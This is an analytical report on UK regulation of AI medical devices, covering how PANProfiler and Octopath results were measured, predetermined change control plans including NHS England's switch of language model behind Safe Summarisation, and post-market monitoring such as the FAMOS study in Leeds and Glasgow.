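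When the reference is imperfect, developers can report "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The arithmetic is the same, as Panakeia, the maker of PANProfiler, pointed out in its case study for the MHRA. The new names avoid implying that the reference is always right, but they don't show which test is right when the two disagree. To find out, a developer needs a more accurate third test. It should run that test on some of the cases where the first two agree as well as those where they disagree, or it will miss the errors they share.

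### PANProfiler's results

Cells normally repair small copying errors in their DNA. In 10–20% of bowel cancers this repair system is faulty, and these cancers often respond well to immunotherapy. Laboratories look for the fault by staining the tissue for four repair proteins or by testing its DNA. PANProfiler instead predicts the result from the ordinary stained slide pathologists already use to diagnose the cancer. It labels each slide "unstable" (faulty repair), "stable" or "indeterminate".

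Panakeia tested it on 2,636 slides from 791 patients at St James's University Hospital in Leeds. The person running the software didn't know the laboratory results. The company published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Measure | Result | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97.9% | 274 of 280 with the fault |
| Specificity | 93.8% | 1,716 of 1,829 without it |
| Correct when positive | 70.8% | 274 of 387 positive results |
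| Correct when negative | 99.7% | 1,716 of 1,722 negative results |
| Definitive answer given | 80.0% | 2,109 of 2,636 |

The counts are of slides, not patients. Slides from the same tumour look alike, so the software will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Because of this, and because only about 95 of the patients had the fault, the company's margin of error for sensitivity (95.4% to 99.2%) is probably too narrow.

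### The cases without an answer

Panakeia calls the last figure in the table the "test replacement rate", because a definitive answer could replace a laboratory test. The sensitivity figure excludes slides without a definitive answer, which can make the AI test look better than it is.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 tumours have the fault. One program gives no answer for 200 tumours, including 30 with the fault. It finds 88 of the other 90 faulty tumours, so its sensitivity is 98%. A second program gives an answer for every tumour and finds 108 of the 120, a sensitivity of 90%. The first program has the higher sensitivity even though it found 20 fewer faulty tumours, because the calculation leaves out those it gave no answer for. A developer could therefore raise a program's sensitivity by having it decline more of the difficult cases.

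The software can still reasonably decline to give a result if the hospital sends those 200 tumours for laboratory testing. If the laboratory classifies them all correctly, the hospital will find 118 of the 120. So developers should report both sensitivity and the share of all positive cases that the software found. For PANProfiler in Leeds, that share was about 86%, mainly because the software returned an indeterminate result for roughly 37 of the 317 slides with the fault.

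The 80% replacement rate also depends on doctors acting on positive results without checking them. Nearly three in ten positive results were wrong, and a wrong one could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that is unlikely to work. If the hospital checked every positive result in the laboratory, the software would replace about 65% of tests.

### Different results from the same hospital

Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues reported an earlier blinded test of PANProfiler in *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* (2025). Many of them work for Panakeia, but University of Leeds researchers kept the laboratory results and calculated the scores. The Leeds part of the study also had 791 patients, almost certainly the same ones as in the Airlock test, but used 3,124 slides. Positive agreement was 92.5% and the software gave a definitive answer for 88% of slides, compared with 97.9% and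 80% in the Airlock test.

The later test therefore missed fewer positives but also returned fewer results, and it used 488 fewer slides. A newer version of the software, more cautious thresholds and stricter rules on slide quality could each explain part of this. A buyer who sees only "98% sensitivity" can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better software.

Counting slides as cases can also mislead buyers. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's *PANProfiler Colorectal* page gives 94% sensitivity and 92% specificity on more than 4,700 "cases" from four sites. These are probably slides from about half as many patients, because Bass and colleagues' blinded test and a further Scottish test used 4,701 slides in total. The developers had also used the Scottish slides to build the model.

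Bass and colleagues judged PANProfiler comparable to laboratory testing, citing reviews in which the laboratory tests had a specificity of about 80%. But those reviews measured how well the tests found Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that causes only some of the faults PANProfiler looks for. A laboratory test that correctly finds a non-inherited fault counts as a false positive in such a review, although it would count as correct in a study of PANProfiler. The laboratory tests are therefore probably much better at detecting the fault itself than the comparison suggests.

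### Version 1.0 against version 1.1

Panakeia also compared two versions of PANProfiler on a smaller set of Leeds slides. Version 1.0 gave definitive answers for 295 of 551 slides (54%), and version 1.1 for 439 of 545 (81%). Sensitivity hardly changed, from 95.6% to 96.0%, and each version missed three positives. Specificity rose from 92.1% to 95.3%. Version 1.1 gave 144 more answers and made 20 errors instead of 21. If these results are repeated elsewhere, the update is a real gain for a laboratory, whether or not it counts as a significant change.

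Panakeia's comparison of the versions may not be fully reliable. Bass and colleagues described a Leeds set of exactly 551 slides that the developers used to choose the model and set its decision thresholds. If the comparison included this set, Panakeia tested the versions partly on slides it had used for tuning, and software usually does better on those than on new ones.

### Octopath's extra dividing cells

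Pathologists count dividing cells to help grade some cancers, but the work is slow and they often disagree about which cells are dividing. Octopath, which is for research use only, finds and counts these cells automatically. At the workshop, its team said it detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. A stain called pHH3, which marks dividing cells, supported "a high proportion" of these detections, but the case study doesn't give the exact proportion. The MHRA treats the figures as illustrative.

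A higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. If pathologists mark 100 cells as dividing and the software marks 132, it may have found 32 that they missed. Or it may have missed ten of theirs and added 42 others, many of which only look as if they are dividing. To find out, researchers could stain the same slides with pHH3 and report how many of the software's extra cells are stained, and how many stained cells the software missed.

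The stain isn't a perfect reference either. *A deep learning framework deploying segment anything to detect pan-cancer mitotic figures* (Shen, Simard and colleagues, 2024) describes a University College London system whose design and headline score match Octopath's. According to the paper, pHH3 can faintly mark cells that are only preparing to divide, and can miss dividing cells on old slides. The team also used the stain to label some of the training images, so the software may have learned the stain's mistakes. Even after a second review, pathologists disagreed about 9.5% of the cells the AI had detected.

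Even if the extra cells are real, counting them may not help the patient. Doctors know what a count means from studies in which people did the counting. Suppose a cancer moves to a higher grade at ten dividing cells. Octopath might count ten or eleven in a tumour where a pathologist counts eight, and the patient could receive stronger treatment even though the tumour is no more dangerous.

The Octopath team proposed a "Hierarchy of Truth", in which molecular evidence and patients' outcomes can outweigh pathologists' consensus. Outcomes are more useful here than molecular evidence. *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning* tested a different automated counter on 14,571 patient samples. Patients with higher counts did worse in every cancer type studied except bowel cancer. This supports automated counting, but doesn't show that a more sensitive count predicts outcomes better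 than a pathologist's count. Researchers could use archived slides to identify patients whose grade would change under Octopath's count, then check whether they did worse than others in their original grade. A clinical study would be needed to show that stronger treatment helps those patients.

Workshop participants also considered a model with about 91% sensitivity that varied noticeably from week to week, which the team attributed to changes in the patient population. The model's average met a fixed target of 90%, but it could still have fallen short in some weeks. But some variation is just chance. If a hospital checked 50 known positives a week, a tool with a constant sensitivity of 91% would usually score from 82% to 98%. The case study doesn't give the size of the swings or the weekly numbers, so it's impossible to tell whether the model's performance really changed.

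The team hoped to reuse evidence from one cancer type when extending Octopath to another. It described F1 scores of about 0.84 across breast cancer, melanoma and neuroendocrine tumours. F1 penalises both missed cells and false alarms. Shen and colleagues, however, reported 0.85 for breast cancer, 0.83 for melanoma and only 0.64 for neuroendocrine tumours. These figures support the view of Approved Body representatives at the workshop, who said that each new tissue type normally needs its own clinical evidence. Pathology in Practice's *New AI foundation model offers faster and more accurate cancer diagnostics* reports that Octopath's newer model, Kraken-1, detects dividing cells across cancers with 86% accuracy, but this average could hide weaker performance on some of them.

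### Staining, scanners and sample preparation

Before software can analyse a tumour, a laboratory preserves the tissue, sets it in wax, cuts a thin slice, then dyes and scans the slice. A thicker slice or a stronger batch of dye makes cells look darker, and a different scanner may change the colours or sharpness. A pathologist can often allow for these differences, but software may misclassify them as signs of disease. PANProfiler standardises colours before its analysis, which helps with variations in dye but can't repair a blurred image or a folded slice.

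The share of slides for which PANProfiler gave a definitive answer varied from 65% in Scotland to 71% in Northern Ireland, 88% in Leeds and 94% in Wales, though the Welsh figure came from only 54 slides. The scanners may not have caused this variation, because the patients and samples also differed and the developers set separate decision thresholds for Leeds and Northern Ireland. Scanning the same slides on several machines would isolate the scanner's effect.

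Bass and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of the images they received. Some had no laboratory result to compare with, while others contained little tumour or had defects such as folds, air bubbles and pen marks. Hospitals will encounter slides like these every week. Most of the study's samples came from surgery, whereas hospitals more often test small biopsies.

The Octopath team drafted a protocol that hospitals could use to check their own scanners and staining. The workshop didn't settle who would be responsible if a hospital changed its stain, skipped the check and got worse results.

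### A national reference dataset

Developers currently choose their own test data, so a buyer can't fairly compare one product's 95% with another's 92%. After reviewing the literature, Panakeia proposed a national dataset with seven parts:

| Part | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Enough cases of the kind the software is meant to assess |
| Correct answers | Results from a validated separate test, with a procedure for resolving disagreements |
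| Laboratory variation | Slides from several sites, stains and scanners, including flawed ones |
| Difficult cases | Borderline results and tumours that vary from one area to another |
| Patients | Age, sex and ethnicity in line with UK cancer patients |
| Statistics | An analysis plan and measures fixed in advance, with results by site and patient group |
| Governance | A named custodian, oversight shared by the NHS, regulators and developers, and rules on access and updates |

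The Airlock's experts didn't test this framework, but it would address several of the problems with PANProfiler's own figures. Every developer would have to use the same slides, including the poor ones, and count its results in the same way.

The main danger is overfitting, or adapting software so closely to one dataset that it does worse on others. If a company tried 20 versions on the national slides and kept the best, part of that version's score would be due to luck. The custodian could prevent this by hiding the answers and limiting the number of attempts, much as the Leeds researchers did. It would also have to keep the test slides separate from any data it released for training.

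The dataset's slides would gradually become a poorer guide to current practice as laboratories bought new scanners and changed their dyes. But replacing them would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. The custodian could add a new batch each year and keep some old slides for comparison. Each hospital would still need to check how the software performed on its own slides.

The hardest part may be deciding who owns the dataset, because someone has to pay for it, decide who can use it and handle patients who opt out. Workshop participants favoured an independent organisation, and suggested roles for the National Physical Laboratory, which develops measurement standards, and UK NEQAS, which runs quality checks for laboratories. The MHRA's phase two recommendations include guidance on choosing performance measures, with worked examples, but not a national dataset. Guidance is quicker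 and cheaper to produce than a dataset, but it can't make results comparable if every company still tests on different slides.

### What regulators, clinicians and patients need explained

Regulators need to understand the model as a whole, including how its maker developed it, which tissue features it relies on and where it fails. Clinicians need to know why it gave a particular result for a patient and when to overrule it.

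An explanation that is useful to a regulator may not help a clinician. Bass and colleagues used heatmaps, which colour the parts of a slide that most influenced the result. For correct positive results, the maps highlighted tissue that often accompanies the repair fault, such as tumour that has lost its normal structure. This could reassure a regulator that the model uses relevant biology. But in a false positive, the map highlighted the same kind of tissue, so a clinician couldn't have told from it that the result was wrong.

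Panakeia instead tried telling clinicians how much of the tissue on each slide was tumour. A second AI model calculated this by dividing the slide into nine kinds of material, such as tumour, mucus and muscle. A clinician could reasonably distrust a "stable" result from a slide with very little tumour. However, the figure describes the quality of the sample rather than the reason for the result, and the second model can make mistakes too. The figure would be useful if PANProfiler made fewer errors on slides with more tumour, but Panakeia didn't report whether it did.

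Patient representatives at the workshop wanted to know when AI had been involved, but participants differed on how much detail they would want. One representative said that waiting for results is among the most stressful parts of having cancer. According to the NHS Innovation Accelerator, PANProfiler can cut the wait from between two and four weeks to less than a day. Patients whose slides come back as indeterminate will still have to wait for the laboratory test, and their doctors should tell them this and explain that the software couldn't produce a definite result.

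## Agreeing updates in advance

Version 1.1 of PANProfiler gave laboratories far more usable answers than version 1.0, but the current rules don't make clear whether an update like this needs a new assessment. Assessing every update would leave hospitals using the older version while they wait. Without any reassessment, though, a device could gradually become a different product from the one that passed.

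Under British rules, the maker of a device with an Approved Body's certificate has to notify that body of any significant change, and the body may reassess the device. The MHRA said in its phase two report that this principle is hard to apply to AI. The guidance is old, many makers look to newer EU guidance instead, and Approved Bodies rely heavily on case-by-case discussion. A company that misjudges whether a change is significant either pays for an assessment it didn't need or releases a change that should have been assessed.

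In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. The Approved Body assesses the plan in advance, and the maker can then release any update that follows it without seeking approval again.

### What a plan contains

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, agreed common principles for these plans in August 2026. According to IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a plan generally has three parts. The first describes the changes and the reasons for them, the second explains how the maker will test and release them, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

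The table shows what this might mean for an invented tool that flags suspected lung tumours on X-rays.

| Element | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model on images from new scanners, for the same patients and purpose |
| Trigger | A hospital using the tool orders a scanner that the model hasn't learned from |
| Evidence before release | Run the old and new versions on the same X-rays, none of which either version has seen |
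| Acceptance threshold | The new version finds at least 92% of tumours overall and 90% on each type of scanner |
| Version control | Number every version and record which hospitals use it |
| Release | Run the new version in the background for a month, then tell radiologists before switching |
| Monitoring and evidence after release | Compare the tool's results with confirmed diagnoses for six months |
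| Rollback | Return to the previous version if the tool finds fewer than 90% of tumours |

If the new version finds only 91% of tumours in testing, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker will usually need approval to lower the threshold to 90%, because that revises the plan. It also can't use the plan to extend the tool to a new purpose, such as diagnosing heart failure.

Clinicians need to know about updates, but if they got a message about every small one, they would soon start ignoring the messages. Participants in Eye2Gene's session at an Airlock workshop in February 2026 preferred a full record that clinicians could consult at any time, with alerts only for changes that matter clinically.

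### Replacing the model behind Safe Summarisation

AI Airlock's most detailed example of a PCCP is for NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, a prototype that drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay. A language model picks out relevant quotes from the clinical notes, then turns them into a summary covering the patient's own account, the examination findings, the assessment and the plan. A clinician accepts each section, edits it or has it rewritten.

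The tool's PCCP covers changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the reference documents and the monitoring settings. In its case study for the MHRA, NHS England tested a switch between two Anthropic language models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plan allows a switch if the old model has a technical problem, its supplier reduces support for it, or a better model becomes available.

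The team first compared the two models on paper, looking at factors such as how Anthropic had trained them, how they handle long documents and how readily they refuse requests. It rated each difference "low", "monitor" or "key difference". It found no key differences, which would have required the team to revalidate the tool before release.

The team did find some differences to monitor. For example, the new model refuses less often, so it might quote passages about overdoses or self-harm that the old one left out. The team recommended extra tests on notes with sensitive content. It also recommended keeping the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering fixed, and treating any later change to it as a separate update.

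Next, the team ran both versions on two weeks of artificial clinical notes. Claude 3.7 acted as the judge and scored the summaries on five measures:

- groundedness, the share of sentences that the notes support
- completeness, the share of important points that the summary covers
- conciseness
- readability
- toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language.

To compare the scores, the team used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are distributed differently enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. NHS England set out in advance what it expected from a successful switch:

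| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| No measure significantly worse | Not met, because readability fell |
| Groundedness significantly better | Not met, because there was no significant change |
| Completeness significantly better | Met |
| User feedback the same or slightly better | Not reported |
| No safety concerns in a brief clinical review | Not reported |
| No increase in risk under ISO 14971 | Not reported |

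On a strict reading, the new model failed. The MHRA said the tool's safeguards block any change that misses its thresholds, so they should have blocked this one. The case study does not record that the model was blocked or signed off. NHS England concluded that the measures had successfully detected a change and that people still had to judge what it meant.

There is a good case for that judgement. The new model's summaries seem to have scored worse for readability because they contained more information, and the judge was told to assume a reader without clinical training. A doctor might well prefer them. But if staff can decide after the test that a failed criterion doesn't matter, the criterion isn't much of a safeguard. NHS England could fix this by deciding beforehand which failures always block a change, such as an increase in invented statements, and which only call for a review, such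 as a small fall in readability. The plan already gives changes a red, amber or green status, which could record the distinction.

The groundedness criterion may have been impossible to meet. When the team put the same notes through the system 500 times, groundedness stayed at 1.0, the highest possible score. If the old model already scored 1.0 in the main test, no replacement could have improved on it.

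### Weaknesses in the test

The new model clearly met only one criterion, which relied on completeness scores. Those scores varied widely over the 500 runs, and NHS England thought its way of measuring completeness was probably inadequate. It also hadn't checked the judge's scores against clinicians' scores.

The team therefore turned to a second method, based on 49 questions that clinicians expected a good summary to answer, such as whether the patient has any allergies. A language model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scores how similar the two answers are in meaning. A score above 0.7 counts as strong agreement, and 0.4 to 0.7 as a partial match. A person reviews anything lower, because it suggests the summary has lost or invented information. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is 0.

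This is more useful than a general completeness score because it shows what is missing, but it only works if the team looks at each question separately. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy but scores 0.9 on the other 48 questions still averages 0.88. The case study's text doesn't give either model's scores, so it's unclear whether the new model would have passed.

A real decline can also produce a result of "no significant difference". With 100 summaries from each model, the share with poor scores could rise from 10% to 25% without the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detecting it at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 from each, a rise of two percentage points would be significant. A better criterion would set the largest decline that clinicians could accept and require enough summaries to rule out anything worse.

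If the supplier withdraws the old model, which is one likely reason for switching, the tool can't roll back to it and would have to fall back on a different model or summaries written by hand. Claude 3.7 was also the judge, so the team would have to score the old summaries again with a new judge before comparing them with later ones.

The case study concluded that managing changes with surveillance and PCCPs together is plausible but unproven in live conditions. Templeman-Coleman (2026) went further in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, writing on behalf of the NHS England team that the tests had shown the combination can be effective. The case study's conclusion is more accurate, because the team used no real patient notes and no clinicians working under time pressure. They also didn't measure how serious the errors were, so an invented allergy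 counted the same as an invented hobby.

### Which changes are significant?

The Airlock's examples show why regulators can't rely on a list of the types of technical change that are significant. Such a list might require a new assessment for a retrained model, for example, but not for a reworded button.

DeepX Health makes DeepX AI, which helps clinicians decide which skin lesions need a specialist's attention. The company asked whether a PCCP could allow it to reduce clinicians' checks on the AI's results in stages and eventually remove them. The model would stay the same, but more cancers could be missed. Suppose the AI misses 5 of 50 cancers and the clinician who checks its results catches 3 of those 5. Removing the check would then raise the number of missed cancers from 2 to 5.

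Workshop participants didn't settle whether a PCCP could ever cover this, but they agreed that any change raising a device's risk class should need a formal reassessment. Removing the clinician could raise the class, so the company's plan would probably have to stop at the point where the class changes. That seems right, because an assessment that assumed a clinician would check each result provides little evidence of how safe the device is without one.

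By contrast, Panakeia's update to PANProfiler refined the data and optimised the model but kept the same purpose, clinical claims, decision logic and risk class. The company saw it as a meaningful improvement with no change in risk. Panakeia has a good argument, but the update could still affect patients' care, because doctors might rely on the extra answers it gives instead of laboratory tests. Whether that is safe depends on how often the extra answers are wrong, so Panakeia would need to report their error rate separately.

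Even a couple of sentences of instruction can change how a language model behaves. Completeness rose significantly when NHS England told Safe Summarisation's model to write as a senior consultant, but readability rose instead when the model was told to write as an administrative assistant with no medical training.

Switching to a different language model is harder to classify. NHS England argued that switching within one supplier's "family" of models is much less risky than switching to another supplier's. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in the February session on updates and surveillance were more cautious. They thought that even a new version of the same model would usually fall outside a PCCP.

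NHS England didn't test a model from another supplier, so its results can't show who is right. Readability fell unexpectedly after the switch within the same family, so models that share a name may still behave differently. But if all such switches were excluded, every device built on a popular model might need reassessment at once when the supplier retired that model. It would be more practical to allow a switch under a PCCP if the new model passes strict tests on real notes, whoever makes it.

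The MHRA tried out a draft flowchart on the participants. Its users first decide whether a change affects the product's intended purpose, then identify what has changed in the product, and finally consider what the effects will be and how regulators should respond. Participants agreed that some changes would probably be significant, such as extending a tool from adults to children or giving the public a tool designed for professionals. They disagreed about how closely regulators should be involved in other changes.

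They also worried about small changes that add up. If a plan lets each update reduce a tool's sensitivity by up to one percentage point, five updates could take it from 95% to 90%, and every one would pass. To prevent this, the maker should compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version the Approved Body originally assessed.

### Adding genes to Eye2Gene

Eye2Gene uses retinal scans to predict whether a patient has an inherited eye disease and which gene is likely to be responsible. It recognises 63 of the roughly 300 genes known to cause these diseases. Its developers want to add more genes as they collect enough scans, without a full reassessment each time.

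Workshop participants discussed listing all 300 genes in the intended purpose, while the product's label would list only the 63. Each new gene would already fall within the intended purpose, and a PCCP could set the test it had to pass before the developers added it to the label. Participants disagreed about whether a PCCP could cover such additions. They agreed that the label should describe only what the tool can currently do, and they were wary of a broad purpose without data to support it.

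Their concern is justified, because an intended purpose that includes 237 genes the tool can't recognise hardly limits the product. The developers noted that the broader the purpose, the harder it is to get a PCCP approved. They also proposed a better option, pairing a fixed clinical claim with a public record of the groups and datasets on which the tool has passed its tests. If that record also listed genes, doctors could see exactly what the tool covers, and new genes could be added without rewriting the claim.

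Adding a gene can also make the tool worse at recognising the others. The developers measure how often the correct gene is among the tool's top five predictions. If the correct gene is fifth on a patient's list and a newly added one ranks above it, it drops to sixth and the prediction counts as an error. So the developers have to retest all the genes, not just the new one.

A rare disease may have very few patients to test. If the tool gets 8 out of 10 patients right for a new gene, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. Genetic testing, which normally provides the correct answer, is also inconclusive in more than 40% of these patients.

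The developers proposed that updates could stay within the PCCP as long as top-five accuracy was between 68% and 98%. For the separate model that predicts whether a disease is inherited, the range was 70% to 98%. They presented 70% as the lowest clinically acceptable accuracy, but that model currently achieves 93%. An update could therefore raise wrong results from 70 to 300 per 1,000 patients and still be within the range. A PCCP should also limit how much worse an update can be than the version it replaces.

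The upper limit is meant to catch overfitting, which can produce a suspiciously high score. Testing on patients from new hospitals would be a better check, because a fixed limit would also block a real improvement to 99%. Workshop participants found that the whole plan needed much more detail, particularly on how the developers would decide on changes.

### Improving results on darker skin

DeepX Health also proposed using a PCCP to correct weak performance in particular groups of patients. British collections of skin images include too few patients with darker skin, so a model trained on them may miss more cancers in those patients. The company wanted to agree in advance that if monitoring revealed such a gap, it could retrain the model and release the improved version without a full reassessment.

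This is one of the best arguments for PCCPs, because a slow approval process would prolong a known inequality. Participants supported the idea in principle, provided the company set performance limits in advance and kept the intended purpose the same. But retraining a model to do better for one group can make it worse for another. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cancers:

| | Cancers | Found before retraining | Found after retraining |
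|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 855 (95%) | 828 (92%) |
| Darker skin | 100 | 80 (80%) | 90 (90%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 935 | 918 |

Retraining narrows the gap in detection rates between the groups from 15 percentage points to 2. The retrained model finds 10 more cancers in patients with darker skin but misses 27 more in patients with lighter skin. The update would pass under a PCCP that only required a smaller gap, but fail under one that only required the total number of cancers found not to fall. Neither rule is enough by itself, so the plan should set a minimum detection rate for each group and limit how far any group's rate can fall. If the retrained model can't meet both requirements, the company should try other ways of training it.

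The company also needs suitable images. Participants discussed using data from other countries, which could help if the patients and cameras were similar enough to those in the UK. They were more doubtful about training on artificial images, which can amplify existing bias. They thought such images were more useful for testing, but bias could be a problem there too. Image-generating software trained on few real cancers on dark skin may produce unrealistic ones, and a good score on those would be weak evidence that the product can recognise real cancers.

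If neither source is good enough, the company could exclude the affected patients from the product's intended purpose. That would protect them from a poor test but also deny them a useful one. It would be better to collect representative data before the product goes on sale, as participants recommended. Companies shouldn't use a PCCP to justify selling a device with a known weakness on the promise of fixing it later.

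### The draft law

Makers can't yet rely on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in British law. The MHRA (2026) published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on 8 May through the World Trade Organisation's notification system. The regulations would give PCCPs a formal legal basis in Great Britain for the first time. The MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) says that PCCPs would streamline regulation by letting makers identify and manage specific changes in advance.

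*Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, a summary by the industry network Medilink South West, sets out the main conditions. Changes would have to stay within the approved plan, and the manufacturer would need a sound quality system, risk management and data from the device in use.

The regulations were still a draft in mid-2026. Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou (2026) described them as proposals in *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation*, a review of the first half of the year for the law firm Sidley Austin. The MHRA's case study report calls the draft "now in place", but that can only mean that the agency had published it.

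The MHRA says the PCCP provisions cover only products that an Approved Body oversees, which leaves out class I devices and general IVDs (the lowest-risk category of IVD under current rules). Two of the Airlock's examples would therefore not qualify. NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as a class I device, and PANProfiler is a general IVD.

The exclusion makes some sense, because a PCCP is meant to avoid repeated outside assessments, and makers can already update these products without an Approved Body's permission. But the exclusion also means that no outsider has to check whether a maker's thresholds are sensible. NHS England wrote Safe Summarisation's plan, ran the tests and interpreted the failed criteria itself.

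The exclusion may affect fewer IVDs in future. The draft regulations would replace the current IVD categories with four classes, A to D. Some general IVDs, such as companion diagnostics (tests that show whether a particular medicine suits a patient), would move into class C and need an Approved Body. If general IVDs are excluded because they have no Approved Body, these products should then be able to use PCCPs.

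### How the United States does it

The United States is several years ahead. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, says that a 2022 law explicitly authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept PCCPs. The FDA had already let companies include them in applications for some time.

The FDA assesses these plans itself, whereas in Britain several Approved Bodies would assess them. One might allow a new language model under a PCCP while another required a full reassessment, which would give companies a reason to choose the more lenient body. The MHRA has recommended that Team AB develop shared guidance on AI, which would reduce this risk if it included worked examples of acceptable plans.

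The draft regulations would give devices approved in Australia, Canada or the United States a quicker route to the British market, but for most software an Approved Body would still have to review whether any PCCP was appropriate. A plan to retrain a skin cancer tool on patients in Florida, for example, might need different data and thresholds before the company could use it for patients in Glasgow.

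## Monitoring devices in use and the people who check them

An agreed plan for updates is little use unless someone notices that a device has got worse. An AI tool that reads chest X-rays can get worse without any change to its software, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. Engineers call this drift. As the people who check the tool come to trust it, they may also start accepting its output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias.

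### What makers must do after sale

*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, which took effect on 16 June 2025, require makers to have a written plan for gathering evidence about a device throughout its expected lifetime. The plan must cover complaints, users' experience and problems with similar products. It must also include "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing the device's risks, but the maker chooses them.

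The maker must then summarise the evidence in a report and, according to the MHRA's *Requirements of the manufacturer's PMS system*, update it at least every three years for a class I device or general IVD, every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III. Approved Bodies review the reports for class IIa and above. The MHRA sees a report only if it asks for one, so the report on a class I device might never be read by anyone outside the company.

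Serious incidents can't wait for the next report. An incident includes a decline in a device's performance, or a wrong result from a diagnostic device that informs a decision about treatment. It is serious if it led, or might lead, to a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The maker has to tell the MHRA within:

- 2 days of learning of a serious public health threat
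- 10 days of learning of a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health
- 15 days of learning of any other serious incident (the limit used to be 30).

An incident can be reportable even if nobody was harmed. In its *Vigilance reporting requirements*, the MHRA counts a missed or delayed diagnosis as indirect harm, and asks whether serious harm could follow if it happened again. If an AI tool misses a collapsed lung but the radiologist spots it, the maker may still have to report the miss, because another radiologist might not spot it.

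Makers must also report trends, so in principle the law already covers gradual decline in a device's performance. A trend is a significant increase in the number or severity of incidents that could upset the balance between a device's benefits and risks, and it can include incidents too minor to report individually. One of the MHRA's examples is a diagnostic test that produces significantly more false negatives than its instructions state.

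### Why incident reports miss gradual decline

The MHRA accepts makers' reports only through MORE, which makers also use to report corrective actions, such as a recall or a software update that fixes a safety problem. When the MHRA passes on a Yellow Card report from a patient or clinician, the maker must investigate and either submit its own report or explain why the incident doesn't qualify, though the MHRA can overrule the maker's decision.

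Both systems depend on somebody noticing a problem. Suppose 20 hospitals use a tool that looks for lung tumours on X-rays, and each hospital sees 60 tumours a year. If the tool's detection rate falls from 90% to 85%, it misses nine tumours a year at each hospital instead of six. That is one extra miss every four months, and staff may not discover it until long after the X-ray. Radiologists already know that the tool misses some tumours, so they have no reason to think this one is unusual. Across the 20 hospitals, the tool misses 60 more tumours a year, possibly without anyone reporting one.

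In its phase two report, the MHRA said that the surveillance rules rest on the assumption that changes in performance are discrete and detectable. This criticism is slightly overstated, because the rules also require manufacturers to report trends. In practice, though, manufacturers usually can't see the hospital records that contain the figures they need to calculate a trend.

The MHRA has received few reports about AI devices. According to its account of an Airlock workshop in March 2025, participants suggested several explanations. The devices might be working well, or people might not know what to report or how. Some makers may fear that a report looks like an admission of fault, and some clinicians may not realise that the Yellow Card scheme covers AI. Participants also heard anecdotes of AI errors in the NHS that weren't widely known, which suggests that good performance isn't the whole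 explanation.

Other participants worried about the opposite problem, that reports of every wrong diagnostic result would swamp the system. But the law only requires makers to report individual incidents that are serious. A maker with many similar serious incidents and a known cause can also ask to report them to the MHRA in periodic summaries.

### The FAMOS study in Leeds and Glasgow

In the pilot, Newton's Tree tried to detect problems before anyone had to report them. Its monitoring service, FAMOS, shows three measures on a dashboard:

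- input quality, or whether the X-rays look unusual
- AI outputs, or how often the tool reports each finding
- agreement, or how often staff accept the tool's results.

None of the three requires anyone to know the correct diagnosis, which makes the service cheap to run but limits what it can show. Data about individual patients stay in the hospital, and makers and regulators see only combined trends.

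The company installed FAMOS at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, and ran chest X-ray tools from Qure.ai and Annalise on old X-rays. At each site, four members of staff read the same 180 X-rays over three months, in ten sessions of 18. For each X-ray, they accepted or rejected the AI's findings as a whole.

The MHRA published interim findings in October 2025. In September 2026, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues published the final analysis in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Several of them work for Newton's Tree. They don't name the sites, but their descriptions of the staff match Leeds for site 1 and Glasgow for site 2.

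| | Interim account | Final analysis |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays processed | About 3,000 planned | 898 in Leeds, 564 in Glasgow |
| X-rays read by staff | "180 reports" at two sites | 180 at each site, or 1,440 decisions by eight people |
| Agreement in Leeds | Stable | Stable |
| Agreement in Glasgow | Rose, described as over-reliance | Rose, but the cause is unclear |
| Input quality in Glasgow | Twice as many image artefacts as Leeds | No result, because the data were lost |

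The dashboard worked technically, and X-rays appeared on it after an average of 20 seconds. In Leeds it marked 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or marks on the image. The number 78 doesn't mean much, because the researchers set the cut-off slightly above the score that 90% of the X-rays fell below. The system would therefore have marked just under a tenth of any collection, however good or bad.

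The researchers tracked the AI's outputs with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The software estimates how likely the AI is to report a particular finding in a patient of that age and sex, then compares this with what the AI reports. One surprising result hardly changes the running total, but a run of them in the same direction pushes it over an alarm limit. The researchers looked for a doubling or halving of the odds of each finding.

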